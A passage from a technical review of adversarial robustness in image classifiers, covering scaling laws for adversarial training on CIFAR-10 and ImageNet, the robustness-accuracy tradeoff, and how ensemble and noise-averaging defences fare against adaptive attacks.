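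The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number, since the 2023 network scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 one with half as many generated images. Changes to the architecture have added less. A redesigned WideResNet trained on the same number of images reached 71.07%.

In 2022, the best robust accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard was 38.14%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) beat this by 3.64 points, mainly by distorting the training images less. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved the results further by replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues then scaled up and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. To save computation,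 they ran most of the training on shrunken images. Their network processed 5.12 billion images at 84 by 84 pixels and about 45 million at higher resolutions.

### Why robust learning needs more data

Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which loss on attacked training images keeps falling while accuracy on attacked test images declines. Ordinary networks can usually go on training long after they fit every training image without getting much worse on new ones. A common remedy is to keep the version of the network from the most robust point in training. More data addresses the cause directly, because a network that trains on each image only once is less likely to memorise it.

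Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that some tasks need far more examples to learn robustly than to learn at all. A small version of the kind of data they analysed shows why. Each input has 3,072 numbers. Inputs in one class follow a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s, and inputs in the other follow the same pattern with every sign flipped. Each number also has random noise added, with a standard deviation of 4. A learner can use a single labelled example as its weights. It multiplies each weight by the matching number in a new input and adds up the products. The noise mostly cancels in the sum, so the learner classifies more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

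The attacker doesn't have to put up with this cancellation. Moving every number by 0.5 against the sign of its weight shifts the score by

0.5 × Σ|wᵢ| ≈ 0.5 × 3,072 × 3.3 ≈ 5,050

while the average score is only 3,072, so accuracy drops to about 2%. The weights are this large because they are mostly noise. If the learner averages 16 examples, the noise in its weights shrinks to a quarter, the attacker can shift the score by only about 1,800, and nearly every input keeps its class. One example was enough to learn the task, but not to learn it robustly.

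Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved what sounds like the opposite. They consider a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack, a learner can get its robust error below η, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples of order

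(d + log(1/δ)) / η

This is the same as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, and it holds for any set of changes the attacker may make. Earlier bounds could grow exponentially with d.

The two results are compatible. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound covers the worst possible data, for which ordinary learning already needs many examples. Schmidt and colleagues' data are easy to learn in the ordinary way, so the extra examples needed for robustness are noticeable. The bound also gives no useful number for CIFAR-10, because a network with millions of parameters has a VC dimension far above 50,000, the number of training images.

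The proof may matter more in practice for what it shows about adversarial training. An idealised version of adversarial training, which picks the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on attacked training examples, can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier exists and d is 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner instead trains many classifiers, each on a random subset that includes each example with probability one half, and takes a majority vote. The proof leaves out each example in turn and tests the vote on it. A classifier is right about every allowed version of the examples it trained on, so any classifier that errs on the left-out example must have trained without it. Counting the subsets shows that the vote can fail this test on at most 60d examples, however large the training set is. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that such voting might reduce robust overfitting in real networks,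 but they haven't tried it.

### A ceiling near 90%

Since more data and larger networks both help, perhaps enough of each would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven grades of image quality and made a fresh image for nearly every training step. The training method was TRADES with ten PGD steps, mild label smoothing and weight averaging. Their main formula is

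L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E also depend on image quality, which the researchers measured by how closely the statistics of the generated images match those of real ones. They fitted the formula using some quality levels and checked that it predicted the loss at others.

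Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for language models. The number is much higher because every image goes through ten attack steps and an image network applies each parameter at many positions. According to the formula, the best way to use a given amount of computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. With the same computation, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more data reached 71.59%, one point higher.

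In the longer forecast, accuracy levels off at around 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. The 73.71% network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, from one family of networks and one training method, and its exponent is only a rough estimate. But even if the forecast is wrong by a factor of a million, securing a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel pictures by scaling alone would take a very large amount of computation.

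Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that accuracy would stop at 90% and not 100% because some attacked images no longer show what their labels say. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images, and then the clean originals. They averaged about 64% on the attacked versions, roughly 25 points less than on the originals. If people classified all of the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to where the scaling law levels off. GPT-4, given the same pictures, would score 85.31%.

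They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) chose its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. The attack had changed 39% of these so that most of the people and the network assigned them to the same wrong class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people 96.46%.

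The study is small, and its raters all belonged to the team that expected the result. The estimate of 90.46% may also overstate human accuracy, because people might misread some of the images that the network got right. On the other hand, the raters apparently misread around one in ten of the clean originals too, so the attack doesn't explain all of their errors. The agreement with the scaling law could be partly luck. Still, the 727 images are good evidence that a budget of 8/255 can change what a picture shows, and a classifier that kept the old label for such an image would be wrong in any ordinary sense.

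### Results since the forecast

Later work has reduced the computation needed for robustness without raising accuracy far past 74%. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, takes a trained network and removes small variations of its internal features around their averages. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the new step reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. When MeanSparse was added to the network that had scored 71.07%, the adapted attack reduced accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%.

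In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and use. Combining this with adversarial training gave 74.32% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with about 35% of the training computation and a sixth of the generated images used for the 73.71% network. Clean accuracy was 90.12%, more than three points below that network's. Robust accuracy was 73.00% against a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, which is a fairer test of a randomized defence.

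Stalder and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit is gradient masking. Their method seemed especially good against changes larger than 8/255, but most of this extra advantage vanished when they designed an attack to get around the filter, though some improvement remained. The improvement also shrinks with scale. In their fits, ten times the computation adds about 3.3 points with the noise and filter and 4.2 points without. They estimate that their method reduces computation two- to eightfold compared with competing methods, which is useful for training such a network today but makes little difference to a forecast of 10³⁰ operations.

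Wang and colleagues' ImageNet result is better evidence that scale improves robustness, since it came mostly from larger models and more data. It doesn't contradict the forecast, which covers only CIFAR-10. The forecast doesn't imply a ceiling for ImageNet either, because ImageNet images have far more pixels and the perturbation budget is smaller.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict however much data there is. In their example, each input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features that each lean towards the correct class by only 0.03, with noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so their average is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 can make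 them all lean the wrong way, so the average is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, attacked or not. In this example, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Real images may not be like this. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that images of different classes in the standard datasets lie much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on them therefore exists in principle, and the loss of accuracy must come from how people train networks. The 727 invalid images complicate this argument, because you can't tell from the distance between two photographs whether a small change can make one of them look like something else. But they are only 7% of the test set. For the other 93%, the argument seems reasonable, and better training should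 be able to reduce the loss of accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together. Between 2017 and 2024 the best CIFAR-10 networks gained about 30 points under attack and 6.5 points on clean images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports improving both over PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. These gains show that earlier methods gave up more accuracy than they had to, but finding out whether adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy requires a comparison with networks trained without it.

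Bunzel (2026) made that comparison in *VanillaBench* for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The third column below covers only models for which he found an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Mean clean accuracy, all robust models | Difference from same architecture | Mean clean accuracy, ten most robust | Difference from best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | −7.92 | 93.65% | −5.85 |
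| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | −4.04 | 93.80% | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | −13.96 | 74.87% | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | −8.52 | 77.94% | −13.06 |

The last column reflects more than the accuracy lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models also have newer designs and often more training data. The same-architecture column isolates that loss better, but it includes many old models that better training would improve. In both columns, the loss is much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Only two of the 186 models beat the ordinary network that Bunzel matched them with, both by less than half a point.

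Accuracy also depends on how large a change the defender prepares for. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for a one-step training method on CIFAR-10 at several sizes of change. At 2/255, clean accuracy was 89.02% and robust accuracy was 76.14%. At 4/255 they were 85.71% and 62.12%, and at 8/255 they were 79.81% and 42.43%.

### Changes that the training did not cover

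Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. For CIFAR-10, this is usually a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value (the L∞ budget). A sticker that covers 25 pixels alters less than 3% of the image, but it can turn black pixels white, a change about 32 times that limit. Rotating an image by a few degrees moves its edges across pixels and can also change many values by far more than 8/255. Both altered images are therefore outside the range that the adversarial training covered.

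*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. One target is a small transformer trained against L∞ changes, which RobustBench lists at 56.14% robust accuracy. When attackers could alter 20 of the 1,024 pixels, most of the attacks reduced its accuracy to between 7% and 16%. A network trained against few-pixel changes kept at least 31.9% accuracy in the same tests.

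Training against one kind of change to an image can make a network more vulnerable to another, according to earlier work that Stalder and colleagues cite. But some protection carries over to kinds of change not used in training. Singh and colleagues found that their architectural modifications improved robustness to these even more than to the L∞ changes used in training. Wang and colleagues' largest model kept 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1 attacks, 14.2 and 12.9 points above the previous records.

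Real attackers have little reason to stay within any of these norms. Some of the attackers who fooled the phishing detector in NIST's taxonomy cropped or blurred their images. A crop shifts almost everything in the picture, so it exceeds a small L∞ budget even though a person barely notices it. The taxonomy also describes a fraudster who wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-verification company. Against attackers like these, a defender would probably gain more from training on crops, blurs and disguises than from a few extra points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

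### Why the errors persist

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, which predict an image's class but are too faint for people to notice. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns. To test this, they altered images so that a network gave a chosen wrong answer, labelled each image with that answer, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, nearly every label was wrong. Yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen class. This explanation fits Tsipras and colleagues' example, in which the weak features are useful until someone attacks them. It also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which can learn the same faint patterns from the same data.

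Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the shape of the region that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for cats as all inputs that it calls a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio:

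d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, d is close to 1.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class fill about 10 of 3,072 possible dimensions, as measured by participation ratio. The images that an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat, for example, fill about 3,060, and a huge variety of them look like noise to people. The pattern is similar for larger images. Real ImageNet photographs of a class fill about 20 of 150,528 dimensions, while the images an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class fill more than 130,000. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the images that match a string of gibberish fill about as many dimensions as those that match "a photo of a bedroom".

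A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is enough to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, which corresponds to a fall in distance from about 22 to 7. A distance of 7 is still four times the largest L2 change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so the ellipsoid shows that distance falls as dimension rises, but not the full size of the effect.

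In tests of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds that lay further from random images. The most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250, 25 times that of photographs. Samples from most manifolds looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable, such as the 71.07% network's horse, dog and deer, whose manifolds had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

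This correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes the errors. The measurements of dimension and distance also overlap, because the sampling starts from noise. If a tiny change to noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples will still be nearly noise and will fill nearly every dimension. Robust networks are also typically only 60% to 70% confident about real images that they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold is much stricter for them and may itself make their manifolds look smaller. A direct test would be to train a network to have lower-dimensional manifolds and see whether it became more robust.

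The two explanations could both be true. Ilyas and colleagues emphasise patterns that help networks classify real photographs, while Salvatore and colleagues emphasise the vast space of images that no training set covers, where ordinary training does not stop a network from being confident.

Both imply that robust networks may still classify images differently from people, and Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to split it from another. The average had to be near 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree.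 The results therefore show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. On these pictures, which were chosen to be difficult, the classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust training had given these networks only some of the distinctions that people make.

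## Does combining several models, or averaging over noise, add protection?

Adversarial training tries to make one network robust. An ensemble leaves each network's errors in place and relies on the other networks to outvote them. Suppose an attack fools each of five models 30% of the time, and fooling one doesn't make it any more likely to fool another. The attack wins the vote if it fools at least three models, which has a probability of

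10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The majority is therefore wrong about 16% of the time, roughly half as often as a single model. With 15 models the figure falls to 5%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves more generally that if models fail independently, the chance that a majority vote fails shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows.

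Voting helps only if the attack usually fails against each model. If the attack fools each of five models 60% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, so voting makes things worse. The models' failures also have to be close to independent. Suppose the attack fools every model on the same fifth of images, and fools each model independently 12.5% of the time on the rest. Each model then fails 30% of the time, and the majority of five fails 21% of the time. Adding more models cannot bring this below 20%.

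Models trained for the same task share weaknesses, which is why transfer attacks work. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) describes 15 digit classifiers. One was trained on ordinary MNIST images, and each of the other 14 on images transformed in a different way, such as by shifting them. On average, 65.88% of the PGD examples built on the ordinary model fooled the others.

An attacker with full access can attack the ensemble directly instead of relying on transfer. Most ensembles average their members' probabilities, and that average is the output of one large network. The attacker can compute its gradient and run PGD as usual, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues defeated their ensemble of twelve networks. With twelve networks, each attack step takes twelve times as much computation as it would with one, but so does every ordinary prediction the defender makes.

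Averaging makes the attacker's job somewhat harder if the models differ. In the linear example used earlier, a budget of 8/255 moved the score by 4.8. If we average five such models whose weights all have size 0.05 but unrelated signs, many of the weights cancel, leaving a typical size of about 0.019. The same budget then moves the averaged score by only 1.8, so the attacker needs a budget about 2.7 times as large to move it as far as before. If the five models have identical weights, nothing cancels and averaging adds no protection.

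### Three ensembles of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked. Using up to 100 images from each dataset, they looked for the smallest L2 change that got past every component at once.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the picture if the classifier's output probabilities differ too much between versions. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defence.

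The second combination uses 21 digit classifiers. One handles all ten classes, and each of the others specialises either in a subset of classes that attacks tend to confuse or in the classes outside such a subset. If the classifiers disagree, the system has low confidence and can reject the input. To attack the system, He and colleagues minimised the total loss of all the classifiers that could vote for their chosen wrong class.

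The third combines three detectors of adversarial examples that different researchers had designed separately, and rejects an input if any of them flags it. To attack it, He and colleagues wrote the classifier and detectors as a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which the function outputs whenever a detector flags the input. An ordinary attack aimed at one of the other ten classes then avoids all three detectors.

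The attacks succeeded on every image. These are the average L2 changes they needed:

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and a generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations forced attackers to make larger changes to the input, most of all for feature squeezing, but most of that increase came from one component. Reducing MNIST digits to pure black and white raised the necessary change to 3.86 without any smoothing, mainly because the digits are almost black and white to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the attack on colour reduction alone needed a change of 0.945, more than the attack on the whole system. Adding a component shouldn't make a system that much weaker, so the attack on colour reduction probably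 missed smaller changes that would have worked.

Detectors built on different principles also shared weaknesses. Adversarial examples that evaded the first detector evaded the second 43% of the time and the third 96% of the time. Examples built against the third evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. The third detector was therefore by far the weakest and added little to the combination.

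### Learning from other models' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training, despite its name, produces a single model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to fix one-step adversarial training, in which a network learns to weaken the attack instead of resisting it. The paper demonstrated the problem on the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. A one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%. The error rate rose to 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step and then a shorter gradient step. Two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so close to the image, a random step helped the attacker more than a step along the gradient.

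The remedy is to compute some of the adversarial training examples on other models, whose parameters stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken an attack computed from another model's gradient. For each batch, the trainer randomly picks either the network itself or one of two or three fixed models, and replaces half of the images with one-step adversarial examples computed on that model. The trainer can compute the fixed models' examples in advance, so each batch takes less computation than in ordinary adversarial training, though the network needs more passes through the data.

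Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with examples built on three models that had played no part in training. These are the error rates at a budget of about 16/255, with the worst result from 20 transfer attacks in the last column:

| Network and training | Clean images | One-step attack, full access | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
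| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Using fixed models cut the worst transfer error by about seven percentage points on both networks. A third fixed model hardly helped, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained and only slightly from the variety of examples.

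The method doesn't protect against an attacker who has the parameters and takes many steps. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of Kurakin and colleagues' network, which had failed against such attacks. The transfer results may also overstate the protection. One-step attacks were the strongest in their tests because iterative examples transferred poorly. Researchers have since made iterative examples transfer better, for instance by randomly resizing the image at each step.

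A 2017 competition showed how much this protection depends on the attacker. The Inception ResNet network came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy against other competitors' attacks on a deliberately easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, and most of the leading final entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the strongest attack. Another entry, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

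*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that training detectors of faked images on adversarial examples from several other models usually lowered attackers' success rates. Leaving any single attack out of the training raised those rates again, so the defender has to anticipate the attacks.

### Training models to disagree

If shared weaknesses are the problem, a defender can train the members together and penalise them for being alike. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted every member to agree on the right answer but disagree about the wrong ones. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), minimises

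Σₖ L(Fₖ(x), y) − α · H(F) − β · log det(MᵀM)

Fₖ(x) is the list of probabilities from member k, and F is the average of these lists. Each column of M holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. For two members, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their columns. Suppose both members give "cat" a probability of 70% for a picture of a cat. If one puts the other 30% on "dog" and the other puts it on "ship", the determinant is 1, the highest possible value. If one gives "dog" 20% and "ship" 10%, and the other gives the reverse, the determinant is 0.36. If both divide the 30% in the same way, it is 0.

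H(F) is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is higher when they are flatter. Pang and colleagues proved that the method needs this term. Without it, the best solution is for every member to give the correct class a probability of 100%, so the members can't differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes. ADP is therefore also a form of output-probability smoothing.

Pang and colleagues expected adversarial examples to transfer less between members that favour different wrong answers. They reported 48.4% accuracy under attack for their strongest CIFAR-10 ensemble at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. In their 2020 study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the ensemble appeared to beat an adversarially trained network at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%, which seemed unlikely. The attacks had used ten steps of ε/10, so they could move a colour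 value by at most ε. But PGD starts from a random point, where a colour value may be almost 2ε from the most damaging value allowed. This may be why PGD was less effective than a near-identical attack that started from the unaltered image. *TRS* (2021), which introduced a rival method, reports only 9.0% accuracy for ADP, Pang and colleagues' method, at ε = 0.01 under 50-step PGD.

Another way to make networks differ is to give them different tasks. In an error-correcting-code ensemble, each class has its own string of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict one digit of the string. One network might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates cats, trucks and birds. The ensemble picks the class whose string best matches the predictions, so an attacker should have to flip several digits at once. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at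 ε = 0.031. They also reported that accuracy fell to nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where any picture can become plain grey, and took this decline as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable steps from the gradient calculation and attacked the logits, which reduced accuracy below 20%. They brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starts.

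Better-designed ensembles may add some protection. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they found that improved code-based ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones, and that adversarial training increased robustness further.

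### Low transfer is not enough

ADP changes what the members predict on ordinary training images, which has only a loose connection with where their adversarial examples lie. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, work on the adversarial examples directly. For each pair of members i and j, training proceeds as follows:

1. Take two random training images, say a ship and a cat.
2. Alter the ship within a small budget until one of member j's hidden layers responds to it as it does to the cat.
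3. Train member i to classify the altered picture as a ship.

The altered image still looks like a ship to a person, but member j now tends to classify it as a cat. The alteration therefore contains patterns that member j associates with cats, and member i learns not to rely on them. Each member in turn learns from all the others. Member i can meet this objective without becoming robust, by relying on fragile patterns that the others don't use. Yang and colleagues intended this, because fragile patterns help accuracy on clean images.

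DVERGE greatly reduces the transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members. With three members at ε = 0.03, 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. But Yang and colleagues describe the ensemble's resistance to white-box attacks as "still quite low".

These results are consistent because the attacker has a different task in each test. The transfer test uses a change designed to fool one member and checks whether it also fools another. A white-box attacker looks for a single change that fools enough members at once, and can usually find one because there are 3,072 colour values to adjust. In the linear example, five models with unrelated weights share almost no weaknesses, but the attacker still succeeds with a budget 2.7 times as large.

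Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy and better resistance to transfer attacks than adversarial training alone, but lower accuracy under white-box attacks that made large changes to the input. Yang and colleagues explain that networks have limited capacity, so capacity used to learn different fragile patterns isn't available for learning robust ones.

*TRS* adds a theoretical account of what makes examples transfer. Its training penalty for two members is

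λₐ · |cos(∇ℓ₁, ∇ℓ₂)| + λ_b · max over x̂ near x of ( ‖∇ℓ₁(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇ℓ₂(x̂)‖₂ )

where ∇ℓ₁ and ∇ℓ₂ are the gradients of the members' losses with respect to the image. The first part pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. It uses the absolute value because exactly opposite gradients would mean that the models contradict each other. The second part uses PGD to find the point near each image where the gradients are largest, and shrinks them there. Without it, two decision boundaries can lie very close together even though the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere.

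The accompanying proof gives an upper limit on how often examples transfer. The limit rises with

εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2))

where B is the largest gradient and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. If the gradients can point the same way, S is 1 and the expression equals 2εB. If they are always at right angles, S is 0 and it equals 1.71εB, only about 15% less. Halving the size of the gradients halves it, so by this measure smaller gradients matter much more than different ones.

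The experiments agree. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD, as *TRS* reports them:

| Training method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Right-angled gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Making the gradients differ did nothing by itself against PGD, but the same ensemble scored 56.1% against one-step FGSM at ε = 0.02, a clear sign of gradient masking. Much of TRS's advantage may come from its second term, which, like adversarial training, searches for the worst point near each image. Even so, TRS's 15.1% at about 5/255 is poor compared with the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' single network scored at the larger perturbation of 8/255.

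A defender can also pick one member of the ensemble at random for each input, so that the attacker doesn't know which model will process it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports tests of this defence on ensembles of three ADP, DVERGE or TRS networks, none of which was robust by itself. An attack designed for random selection lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD did in every case, and by a wide margin for DVERGE and TRS, so testing with Auto-PGD alone would have overstated the ensembles' robustness.

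*E-SMAD* (2026), which proposes an ensemble of student models, describes a recent form of diversity training that also equalises the size of the members' gradients, so that more of them contribute to the defence. *AdROD* (2026) applies diversity to the object detectors in self-driving cars by varying both their weights and their functions. An attack on stop signs succeeded 61% of the time when only the weights varied, 50% when only the functions varied, and 19.5% when both did. The detector's precision score, out of 1, was 0.544 and 0.476 with one kind of variation and 0.424 with both, so the extra protection made it worse at ordinary detection.

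### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

One ensemble defence looked as if it might succeed without adversarial training. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds the ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several copies of the picture at different resolutions, each with random noise. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that a single overconfident layer can't decide the answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from that class's scores, and returns the third-highest value for each class.

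The defence's reported robust accuracy was up to 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, close to or better than that of the best adversarially trained networks. It needed only one pass through the network per prediction. When its designers altered a blank image to increase its score for "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they do with robust networks and usually don't with ordinary ones.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with the published code and found that it masked its gradients. Plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes, caused mostly by the random noise. They also retrained the final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the designers' attack. It found only 60% of these examples, so its failure to find one doesn't show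 that none exists.

They then improved the attack step by step, at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replacing CrossMax with a plain average to build the examples | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a loss on the logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |

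The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from building adversarial examples against a version of the defence without CrossMax, then using them on the full defence. CrossMax, the rule for combining the layers, had hidden the gradient without removing the errors. Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%.

In the first version of this re-evaluation, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the changes could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. He argued that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when attackers stayed within the budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now save the final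 images and check them with a separate program. The figures above come from the corrected version.

Fort's point is reasonable, because an ordinary network would score about 0%. But the tests used only 100 images per dataset, and the remaining 11% is far below what adversarial training achieved in 2017. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the designers' strongest version, which added adversarial training, because neither the models nor the training code was public. The cat-like features were real but were poor evidence of robustness.

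### Averaging one model over noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that no later attack can overturn. It needs only one model, f. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + noise) = c )

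where the noise on each input number has mean zero and standard deviation σ.

A vote over noisy copies of an image works better than a vote among models because the attacker has to choose the altered image before the defender draws the noise. The members of an ensemble are fixed, so the attacker can search for a change that fools most of them. Under smoothing, the noisy copies of two nearby images come from overlapping distributions, so the share of copies the model labels "cat" can change only gradually as the attacker alters the image.

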